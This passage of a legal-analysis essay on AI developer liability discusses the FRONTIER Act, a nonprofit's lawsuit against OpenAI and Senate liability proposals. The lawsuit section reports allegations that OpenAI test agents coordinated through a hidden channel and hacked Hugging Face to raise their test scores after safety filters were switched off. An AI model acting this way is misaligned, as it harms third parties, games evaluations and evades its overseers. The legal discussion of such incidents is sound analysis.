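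Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have introduced the FRONTIER Act. *AI #179 Part 2*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, describes the bill as taking the California and New York approach to the federal level, with published frameworks and incident reports. Such rules make it easier to learn what a company did about its security, but they don't establish whom it must compensate.

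### Two developments that involve no thief

The first major lawsuit over an AI developer's loss of control concerns the developer's own agents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court on 29 September. According to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), the complaint alleges that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and about 700 joined the attack, looking for data that would raise their test scores. OpenAI had allegedly switched off the filters meant to block dangerous hacking. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

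Causation is much simpler there than in a weight theft, because OpenAI started the tests and its agents did the hacking. The complaint cites AB 316, a California law that stops a defendant from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own. That law would hardly help the hospital, because the company would blame the thief and the attackers, who are people, and AB 316 still lets a defendant dispute causation and foreseeability in other ways.

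LASST is suing OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law, saying it had to divert staff and money to respond to the Hugging Face hack. In 2023, the Supreme Court of California accepted diverted staff time as enough to sue under that law, in a case that a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna. An advocacy group could try the same after a weight theft, but the woman who only fears an attack could not. The statute does not provide damages, and LASST is asking only for an order against further unauthorised access. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the group also calls it unfair for OpenAI to leave others to bear the cost of its decisions. That argument applies at least as well to a company that puts off expensive security.

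The day after LASST sued, a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models over their misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The senators were mainly concerned with rogue agents. If Congress takes up the idea, the hospital's prospects would depend on how the law defined misuse. A law limited to a developer's own systems and its customers would not cover misuse by a thief. A law that covered misuse by anyone would give the developer a duty to the hospital that the OPM, Anthem and Equifax cases do not, though the hospital would still have to prove which model the attackers had used.
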